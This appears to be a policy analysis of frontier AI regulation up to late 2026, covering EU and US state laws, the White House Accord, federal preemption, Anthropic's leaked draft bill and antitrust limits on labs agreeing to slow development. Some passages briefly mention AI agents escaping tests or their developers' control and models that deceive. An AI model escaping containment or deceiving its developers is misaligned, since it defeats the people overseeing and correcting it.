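In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation instead of law for developers of general-purpose models. The developers would follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The proposal failed, and the Act imposes binding duties on these developers. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaching them.

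The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must comply in some other way. The code's safety chapter requires a frontier safety framework. Anthropic had first published one in 2023, and 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one. The chapter also requires signatories to send the framework to the EU's AI Office, report serious incidents and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

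Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code went far beyond the Act.

European lawmakers had already decided to regulate AI when they borrowed the companies' method, so the companies' frameworks had more influence on how the law works than on whether there would be one.

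### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophes, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI opposed it and said such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for cuts to the bill, including to the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm had occurred. After amendments, it judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models for their size, regardless of how people used them.

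SB 53, which he signed a year later, was much closer to what the companies already did. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already publishing both. Developers must also follow their own frameworks, publish and explain any important changes to them within 30 days, and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise concerns about serious dangers.

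The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That is roughly eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate of about $17 billion per quarter, so the law has to deter companies mainly through publicity and the risk of fines for repeated violations.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement before the final vote. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom for a larger concession, proposing that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with a federal agency. Signing either was voluntary, so OpenAI was offering voluntary commitments in place of a state law. California agreed to a much narrower provision, which lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own if the federal one is at least as strict.

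California returned to outside assessment in 2026 with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. That defence would have given companies a strong reason to volunteer for certification, but made it harder for people to win lawsuits against them. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Companies had been inviting outside testers for years, but they chose the testers and the terms. A register gives the public some check on the auditors.

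### New York, Illinois and the states that got less

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. The original RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version that follows SB 53 closely, drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The final version kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

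This is the best evidence that a law based on company practice can also limit later laws. Both chambers had already voted for the stricter text, and a replacement was available because California had written the companies' own practices into law. But Hochul might have weakened the bill anyway, using different text.

Amodei lists RAISE, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass. He says the company chose transparency because nobody yet knew what the risks would look like, and companies' disclosures could provide evidence to guide stricter laws later. By June 2026 he thought that evidence existed and disclosure was no longer enough.

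Elsewhere, governments stopped or weakened laws more directly. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as SB 53 does. A House committee approved it without dissent. The Trump administration then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, unseated a state senator in June and plans to reintroduce it.

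Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May after xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. The new version relies on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complains that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, asked the governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

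Each of these outcomes can be explained without a voluntary programme. A letter from the White House and two lawsuits are more direct ways to weaken a law than making voluntary commitments.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a better test of whether voluntary restraint forestalls regulation. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's response to the summer's safety failures.

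Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team should make sure the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should independently check the same thing, and a committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

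The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump, 80, Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Crusade With Embarrassing Mistake*. The government does not appoint an auditor, and the companies have not agreed on a common testing method. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to accept embedded evaluators. That promise went further than the accord because the evaluators would stay, while an auditor might visit only once a year. The accord did ask more of signatories that had not made that promise.

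Some officials treated the White House AI accord as a substitute for law. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and Sacks announced that they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Its text supports his view, since it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

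But Trump had opposed stricter rules for weeks before the accord. He had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and called people who raised safety concerns traitors. He dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces". The accord gave him a better answer to his critics, but there is little reason to think it changed his mind.

The timing also counts against the forestalling theory in Congress, where talks on AI safety stalled before the accord was signed and so cannot have stalled because of it. On the morning of the signing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks between the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said the committee would not act before the November election because the two parties had not agreed on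 a bill.

Some senators still pushed for AI legislation afterwards. On 30 September Senator Hawley, a Republican, said he would introduce a bill to make companies liable for agents they had designed recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He answered "no, no, no" to the idea of AI executives writing the rules. By the next day a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner, who vowed to keep pushing it, according to Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Warner and two other Democrats also put forward an AI Risk Management and Security Act.

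The accord might still have made some legislators less willing to act, and there would be no record of the bills they didn't introduce. But in December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that Congress had more AI bills than before, and it quoted no lawmaker who thought the accord made them unnecessary.

The administration relied only partly on self-policing. On 30 September a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

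US consumer protection law forbids deceptive practices, so the FTC can act against a company whose public promises mislead its customers. It acted against Facebook over its privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. A voluntary promise about AI safety could become partly enforceable in the same way, without a new law. A company that fears this may word its next promise more vaguely.

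### Federal preemption in December 2026

The main argument in Congress over AI is whether federal law should override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the FTC sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law.

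The most important bill began in June as a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have written existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). More than 200 state lawmakers objected to the three-year override.

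The two introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, the subjects that SB 53 and RAISE had taken from company practice.

In November Trahan published an outline that turns the override into a floor. If a federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident and New York gave them 72 hours, New York's deadline would stand under a floor, but companies could take the 15 days under full preemption. The outline would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

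CCIA still wants one national standard. Its chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption he assumes. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued more convincingly at a debate that conflicting rules burden small businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Alan Butler of EPIC replied that Congress could make the rules consistent by matching the strongest state protections.

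Democrats will control both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, or write a bill that Trump would sign. According to AP, lawmakers have not agreed on the main contents of a bill or on preemption.

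### The bill Anthropic circulated

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". In October it confirmed that it was circulating its own federal bill, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Bullock of LawAI later cited this draft in criticizing Amodei. The draft is better evidence of the company's aims than Amodei's essays because it contains the legal terms.

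The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish the findings, give independent evaluators access and maintain strong security. Anthropic says it already does all of this. The government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion of damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the danger would also have had to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

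Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* points out that the wording mirrors SB 53. California uses similar figures to define the risks that developers must assess and describe. Anthropic's draft instead made them the minimum that the Commerce Department would have to prove to a federal judge before it could stop a model, and no other agency could stop one.

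The word "imminent" matters a great deal. If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $200 billion of damage over the next year, the expected damage is $2 billion, twice the threshold, but a judge could reasonably find that the damage was not imminent.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) lists further weaknesses in the draft. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Bullock expects such auditors to compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. A judge deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm the order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also have overridden SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, the laws Amodei had boasted of helping to pass.

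In the draft's defence, Bullock concedes that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse. The Pentagon had banned Anthropic in February, and the government's June order then kept the company's most advanced models offline for nearly three weeks. Bullock also considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information, and calls it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories have done. Hashim praises its provisions on security and on AI systems that escape containment.

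Fear of an arbitrary government explains why a judge must approve an order to stop a model, but not why the approval must come before officials can act. It also doesn't explain the self-certified auditors or the override of state laws. A law could let officials stop a model for, say, 14 days and require a court's approval for anything longer. That would protect the company from a long political vendetta and the public from a model too dangerous to leave running until a hearing.

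In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz also objects to the timing. He believes Anthropic was trying to get state laws overridden while Republicans still controlled Congress. If he is right, Anthropic was trying to forestall stricter laws by getting a modest federal one passed.

Anthropic retreated quickly. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) found the company on the defensive four days after the leak, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it promised changes. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough". Six weeks later, Amodei asked for a law that would leave states largely free to adopt stronger protections, and promised to make it one of his top priorities. Bullock thinks the October draft fits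 the company's earlier lobbying, so he doesn't believe it was a mistake.

### Where the companies put their money

Official records help little in deciding who is right about Anthropic. US companies must report how much they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but not which side they take. For 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported about $3 million and Meta about $26 million. The public learned the terms of Anthropic's bill only because somebody gave it to Politico.

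Leading the Future, a political committee that wants a single, light national standard for AI, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its largest backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees, which back industry-friendly candidates.

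Brockman's political donations are his own, not OpenAI's. But he signed the White House Accord for the company, according to The Daily Beast, and co-wrote its November principles on limiting superintelligence. Lawmakers who hear OpenAI ask for limits can also see what its president funds in elections. Meta is more consistent, since Zuckerberg has publicly opposed a coordinated slowdown and funds candidates who are unlikely to impose one.

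Anthropic's $20 million is a costlier sign of support for regulation than an essay, and it went to people who oppose weak federal preemption. That makes the October draft harder to explain, unless the company's lobbyists and its donors' strategy had different goals, or the company wanted strong rules for the industry and strong protection for itself. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that the company also decided in September not to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing. The practical case for the compulsory tests Amodei asks for is that a company can skip voluntary ones.

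### Who would control Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis proposes a middle way, a standards body for frontier AI. Sacks attacked this idea in August as an AI version of FINRA, but FINRA is under more public control than the comparison suggests. American brokers pay for it and generally have to belong to it, and it can fine them or expel them from the business. But its board has more public members than industry ones, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve its rules and can overturn its penalties.

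An AI body with all of these features would be a regulator that the industry funds but does not control. Without the government agency overseeing it, the body could be as weak as Responsible Care. The accord is closer to a body without that agency, since its signatories are to meet and set standards among themselves.

FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. If six AI companies paid equal fees, each would supply a sixth of the budget, and a threat to leave would be serious unless the law made membership compulsory. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that AI's spread "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". A standards body run by the six signatories would be open to the same objection.

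### First draft or substitute

The cases divide unevenly between the two predictions:

| Case | Better supported | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments | First draft, of an executive order | Congress passed nothing |
| EU code | First draft | Lawmakers had already decided to regulate |
| SB 53 | First draft | Legislators dropped the audits |
| RAISE | Both | The governor might have weakened it anyway |
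| SB 315 | First draft | Anthropic later proposed to override it |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | First draft | Lawmakers had wanted audits since SB 1047 |
| White House Accord | An attempt at forestalling, with no clear effect | Trump already opposed stricter rules |

SB 53 is the most convincing of these, because California passed it before the break-ins of 2026 caused alarm. Its provisions also fit the theory fairly well. Companies commonly published frameworks and model reports, and this became a legal requirement. Few companies promised to stop, and New York removed the nearest legal equivalent, a ban on deploying unreasonably risky models. Incident reporting is an exception, since it became law although few companies had been reporting incidents to governments.

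A match between company practice and law doesn't prove that the practice led lawmakers to write the law. Companies may have adopted some measures because they expected a law to require them. Legislators were discussing SB 1047 in 2024 while several companies were still writing their first frameworks. Politicians may also prefer to require what the largest companies can already do, because such rules meet less opposition.

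By late 2026 the causes are even harder to separate. The FRONTIER Act's first draft came out before the Hugging Face attack. Trahan rewrote it after the attack, after the companies called for a slower pace, and after an election in which more than half of voters told NBC that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Any of these could have made the bill stricter. The companies' announcements were partly a response to the attack, so they would have coincided with demands for law even without influencing them.

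The new Congress could test whether the accord's six signatories would accept its four layers as law by putting them into a bill that adds penalties and leaves stronger state laws in place. The signatories have already said they are committed to the controls whether or not anyone requires them. If they support the bill, the accord will have served as its first draft, but lobbying against it would show that they prefer voluntary controls to legal requirements.

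## When competitors may agree to slow down

The companies that signed the White House Accord could safely promise the president that they would monitor their models. But agreeing with one another to train those models more slowly could break US antitrust (competition) law, however good their reasons.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". The legal scholar Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a Section 1 case needs an agreement, so a company that delays a model on its own raises little concern.

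Customers can leave a company that slows down alone, but they have nowhere better to go if all the leading companies slow down together. In the two-company game, part of each company's gain from both slowing down could come from not paying for improvements that customers would have enjoyed. Antitrust law is meant to prevent this kind of profit.

An offer to slow down can carry legal risk even before a competitor accepts it. In 2010 the truck-rental company U-Haul settled an FTC charge that it had invited its rival Budget to raise prices, partly through remarks its chief executive made on a call with investors. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Anthropic's offer has a similar form, though preventing a disaster is a much better motive than raising prices.

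### Agreements that courts condemn or weigh

American courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal *per se*, so the companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Price fixing is the standard example, and agreements to limit output are usually illegal *per se* too. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

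A limit that would be illegal on its own can be lawful if companies reasonably need it for a lawful joint purpose. This is called an ancillary restraint. Suppose two developers build a test for dangerous hacking skills and, to support that work, agree not to release the models they are testing until testing is finished. Clubic, a French technology site, points out that this defence becomes much weaker if the pause is the main purpose of the agreement.

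The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court would view an agreement that says "we will collectively slow capability development" very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. But companies can't make a slowdown lawful just by describing it as research, because a court would also look at what they did.

### The engineers and the carmakers

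An ethical rule of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the US government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, shoddy work and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

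The Court held that judges applying the rule of reason may consider only how an agreement affects competition, because Congress has already decided that competition is good, apart from the exceptions it writes into law. The Court did not find that cheap engineering was safe. An AI company that told a court that competition was making it reckless would be repeating the engineers' argument.

Felstead suggests that judges might be more lenient with AI companies because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside the transaction. The scale is certainly different, but a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so harm to outsiders does not distinguish the cases very well.

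The European case concerned technology rather than prices. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million, about $1 billion. Between 2009 and 2014 the two companies and Daimler held regular technical meetings about systems that remove nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. All three could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, but they agreed not to compete by doing so. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

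The Commission ruled that the carmakers' promise not to outdo one another was illegal, but told them that they could standardise the filler neck for the cleaning fluid and jointly develop software to control the dose.

AI companies could make the same mistake with a safety standard. If they agree that every model must pass at least 90 percent of a set of safety tests, each company can still try to reach 99. If they also agree not to go beyond 90, they have done roughly what the carmakers did. A joint limit on capability differs because it is meant to make the product safer, whereas the carmakers' agreement kept their cars dirtier. The decision still shows that competitors can break the law by agreeing how fast to improve a product, even if they never discuss its price.

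### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent every individual in the United States who bought a subscription to one of these services from 12 September onwards.

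The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to limit how quickly they would improve their most advanced models. Most of their evidence is public. They cite the essay, the rival chief executives' endorsements and the employees' July statement. Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that they also allege contacts and meetings in the preceding months. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) points out that the complaint even includes Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver.

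The plaintiffs claim that subscriptions are worth less if models improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They want damages and an order forbidding the companies from jointly limiting development speed, computing power, training or release dates. Each company could still take safety measures on its own. Scripps News reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. They object to companies that "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to the complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

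The plaintiffs may have trouble proving an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts suggesting an agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. After the break-in at Hugging Face, each company had its own reason to favour caution, and an executive who praises a rival's essay has not necessarily promised anything. The evidence of private contacts is stronger for some defendants than for others. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has confirmed several weeks of safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He did not mention SpaceXAI, whose best-known link to the alleged pact is Musk's public endorsement.

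Harm will be hard to prove too. The plaintiffs sued within a week of the alleged agreement, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 four days later. The plaintiffs would have to show how good the models would have been without an agreement, and give evidence of how much the difference was worth to subscribers. As a hypothetical example, if slower progress made a $20 monthly subscription worth 2 percent less, or 40 cents, the loss for 10 million subscribers would be $48 million a year. Successful antitrust plaintiffs collect three times their losses, so the companies would owe $144 million for each year.

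As of 21 September, no court had ruled on the claims, according to Arab 48. Courts often take months to decide whether such a complaint can proceed. If this one does, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages about release dates and computing plans, which would be much better evidence of an agreement than social media posts.

The suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails. Clubic reports that a government investigation of this kind could take years, require millions of pages of documents, lead to the seizure of several hundred employees' devices and still find no wrongdoing.

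### What competition lawyers disagree about

John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies have created an antitrust problem for themselves by how they describe their plans. Competition economists ask first whether an agreement reduces output, and the companies have been openly calling for a slowdown. He thinks they should have emphasised joint work on safety procedures and presented later releases as a consequence of it.

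David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, takes the opposite view. He argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output and helps competition, so he avoids the engineers' mistake of asking a court to choose safety over competition. He also argues that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects such an agreement.

Suppose an agreed delay reduces the industry's output by 5 percent for one year, and without the delay there is a 10 percent chance of an accident that shuts the industry down for two years. The expected loss from an accident is 20 percent of a year's output, so the delay increases expected output. If the chance of an accident is only 1 percent, the expected loss is 2 percent and the delay reduces expected output. Lawrence's argument therefore depends on estimates that experts dispute. A company would also have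 to persuade a judge that its own product was dangerous enough to justify the delay.

Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and former second-in-command of the antitrust division, warns that if the companies agreed not to adopt certain safety measures, they could be accused of manipulating quality, as the carmakers were. He thinks they want an exemption because none of them wants to slow down while its rivals go at full speed.

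Bergmayer's argument is stronger than Lawrence's when companies agree only to slow down. Lawrence's argument becomes much stronger if the delay is a necessary part of joint safety work.

### Four kinds of cooperation

The legal risk grows as an agreement takes more decisions away from the individual company:

| Agreement | What each company still decides for itself | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports | What to build and when to release it | Lowest |
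| Use common tests | What to do about the results | Low to moderate |
| Observe a waiting period | What to build, but not how soon to use or sell it | High |
| Keep below a capability cap | How to build a model, but not how good it may be | Highest |

A company can report how an agent escaped from a test without revealing when its next model is due. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and the same reasoning should apply to information about escaped agents. The antitrust risk increases if reports include release dates, computing budgets or training plans. Contracts with embedded evaluators should forbid the evaluators from passing such details from one company to another.

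Competitors in many industries write common tests and standards, which can help customers compare products. The main danger is that they will use a test to exclude a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against plastic pipe. The Supreme Court refused to exempt them from antitrust law. If a few laboratories that sell closed models wrote a test that no open model could pass, developers of open models could make a similar complaint.

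A waiting period is riskier because it directly delays a product or the research behind the next one. It would be easier to defend if outside testers needed the time. A 30-day wait for a joint test that takes 30 days is part of the test, but if the test takes five days, the companies have to explain the other 25. Anthropic's own 14-day wait involves no agreement, but the same rule would be much riskier if Anthropic and OpenAI promised each other to follow it.

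A cap limits the thing customers are paying for, so it most resembles an agreement to restrict output. The cap that OpenAI's Pachocki proposed includes a safety milestone, which shows that its purpose is safety, but the engineers also had a safety purpose.

Felstead considers a compromise in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders any pauses. He thinks this is easier to defend than a direct agreement. But if one company's failed test makes another stop work, the contracts still act like a joint limit. He also points out that the features that make a pause effective (commitment, notification, verification and penalties) would help prove in court that the companies had made an agreement.

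### What the research act covers

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint work, including research, experiments, testing, prototypes, and the exchange of research information that the project needs. Congress passed the original version in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. Courts must judge a covered project under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of agreeing to the project, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. In the subscription example, that would reduce damages from $144 million to $48 million.

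Anthropic and Google could probably use the act to study together how to detect deception in their models, but it would not cover a promise to stop training new models until the study was finished. The act excludes agreements that restrict a partner's other research, unless the restriction is reasonably needed to protect the project's secrets or results. It therefore leaves out the limit on research, which is the part of a pacing agreement that most needs legal protection.

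A 2004 amendment gives similar protection to organisations that write standards through an open and balanced process, but not to the companies that take part. Hassabis's proposed standards body might therefore qualify, but its members could still face triple damages. Holland & Knight calls the existing protection partial and recommends that companies involve the government.

### Amodei's waiver and Altman's reply

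Amodei wrote in September that the US government should mediate talks among the laboratories "or at least enable" them. He said the government would not have to attend but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law "to begin the work of providing this confidence".

They may disagree less than it seems. OpenAI can admit evaluators, publish test results and discuss security flaws without a waiver. Lehane also said the current safety talks did not need one, and they appear to be about safety cooperation rather than a broad slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Amodei's second step goes further because it includes common limits on progress. If OpenAI wants its rivals to sign Pachocki's cap, its lawyers should be much more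 cautious than Altman was in September.

The Justice Department can say it does not intend to sue over a particular agreement, but it cannot stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing, and a later administration could take a different view. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April the department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he was open to "creative solutions" for AI companies, while promising to crack down on unlawful collaboration. His openness is encouraging, but it would not protect the defendants in *Buist*.

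Only Congress can give reliable protection against all of these plaintiffs. It has done so before in emergencies. During the pandemic in 2020, the Defense Production Act gave medical suppliers an antitrust defence when they coordinated under a government-approved plan.

A narrow exemption for AI is already before Congress. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed to let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Asianet Newsable reports that lawmakers had added the measure to the annual defence bill. Congress was still debating the bill's contents in November, according to Lau and colleagues. The measure would further reduce the legal risk of sharing information, which is already the least risky of the four kinds of cooperation. As described, it would not let companies agree on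 a waiting period or a cap.

AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Hawley told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. Some smaller technology companies also worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, as PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports.

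### Why companies end up asking the government

A company that wants its rivals to slow down has a legal reason to ask for a law instead of a private agreement. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a binding rule are not conspiring. Asking for the rule is lawful too. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railroads could campaign together for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, even if that was their purpose.

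Companies may lobby together for a rule that burdens their competitors, but they may not simply agree to hold themselves back. Joint lobbying also has limits. Lawyers in Washington, DC, who defended poor clients jointly refused new cases until the city raised their pay. The Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that this was illegal *per se*, even though the lawyers were trying to influence the government. AI companies that jointly stopped training until Congress passed a safety law could expect plaintiffs to cite that case.

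The threat of a lawsuit can prevent a private agreement even between companies that trust each other completely. In the two-company game, each company gets 6 if both pace and 4 if both race. A one-in-four chance of a judgment costing 8 would cancel the gain of 2 from pacing. A law that required pacing would give each company the same 6 without the legal risk.

The antitrust risk of an agreement makes a request for regulation even weaker evidence of capture, because a sincere company's lawyers will also advise it to seek regulation. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would greatly benefit Anthropic, whether through regulation or voluntary cooperation. Sacks has dared the companies to pace without the government. Each could lawfully do so on its own, but an agreement to do so would support his cartel accusation and strengthen the subscribers' case.

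As with a proposed rule, the terms of an exemption would be more informative than the request for one. A company mainly worried about accidents could accept an exemption that expires after two years, covers only listed dangers, requires an official to attend the meetings, and includes smaller developers. It would have no reason to seek protection for discussions about prices or customers. A company that rejected those conditions and insisted on broad immunity would give its critics much better evidence than Amodei's essays do.

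## Whether the public believes it

A company that can't safely agree with its rivals to slow down has to persuade voters and officials to slow everyone down. Its warnings may persuade them without making anyone trust the company.

### Trust, fear and support for rules

Surveys often merge trust in AI companies, the belief that AI is dangerous, and support for regulation. Someone who hears Amodei warn that AI agents could take over the internet may become more afraid of AI and more supportive of regulation, but may also wonder why he is building them. Blaze Media's *AI's PR is in the toilet*, an opinion column, compares this to Russian roulette in which "the people loading the cylinder" ask the public to trust them.

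People may believe a warning more readily when it seems to go against the speaker's interest. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966) that a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued for stronger courts than for weaker ones. But some listeners think AI warnings help the speaker. After Anthropic restricted Mythos and Amodei warned again of mass unemployment, Altman called it "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). A listener who agrees with Altman has reason to discount the warning and to trust Anthropic less.

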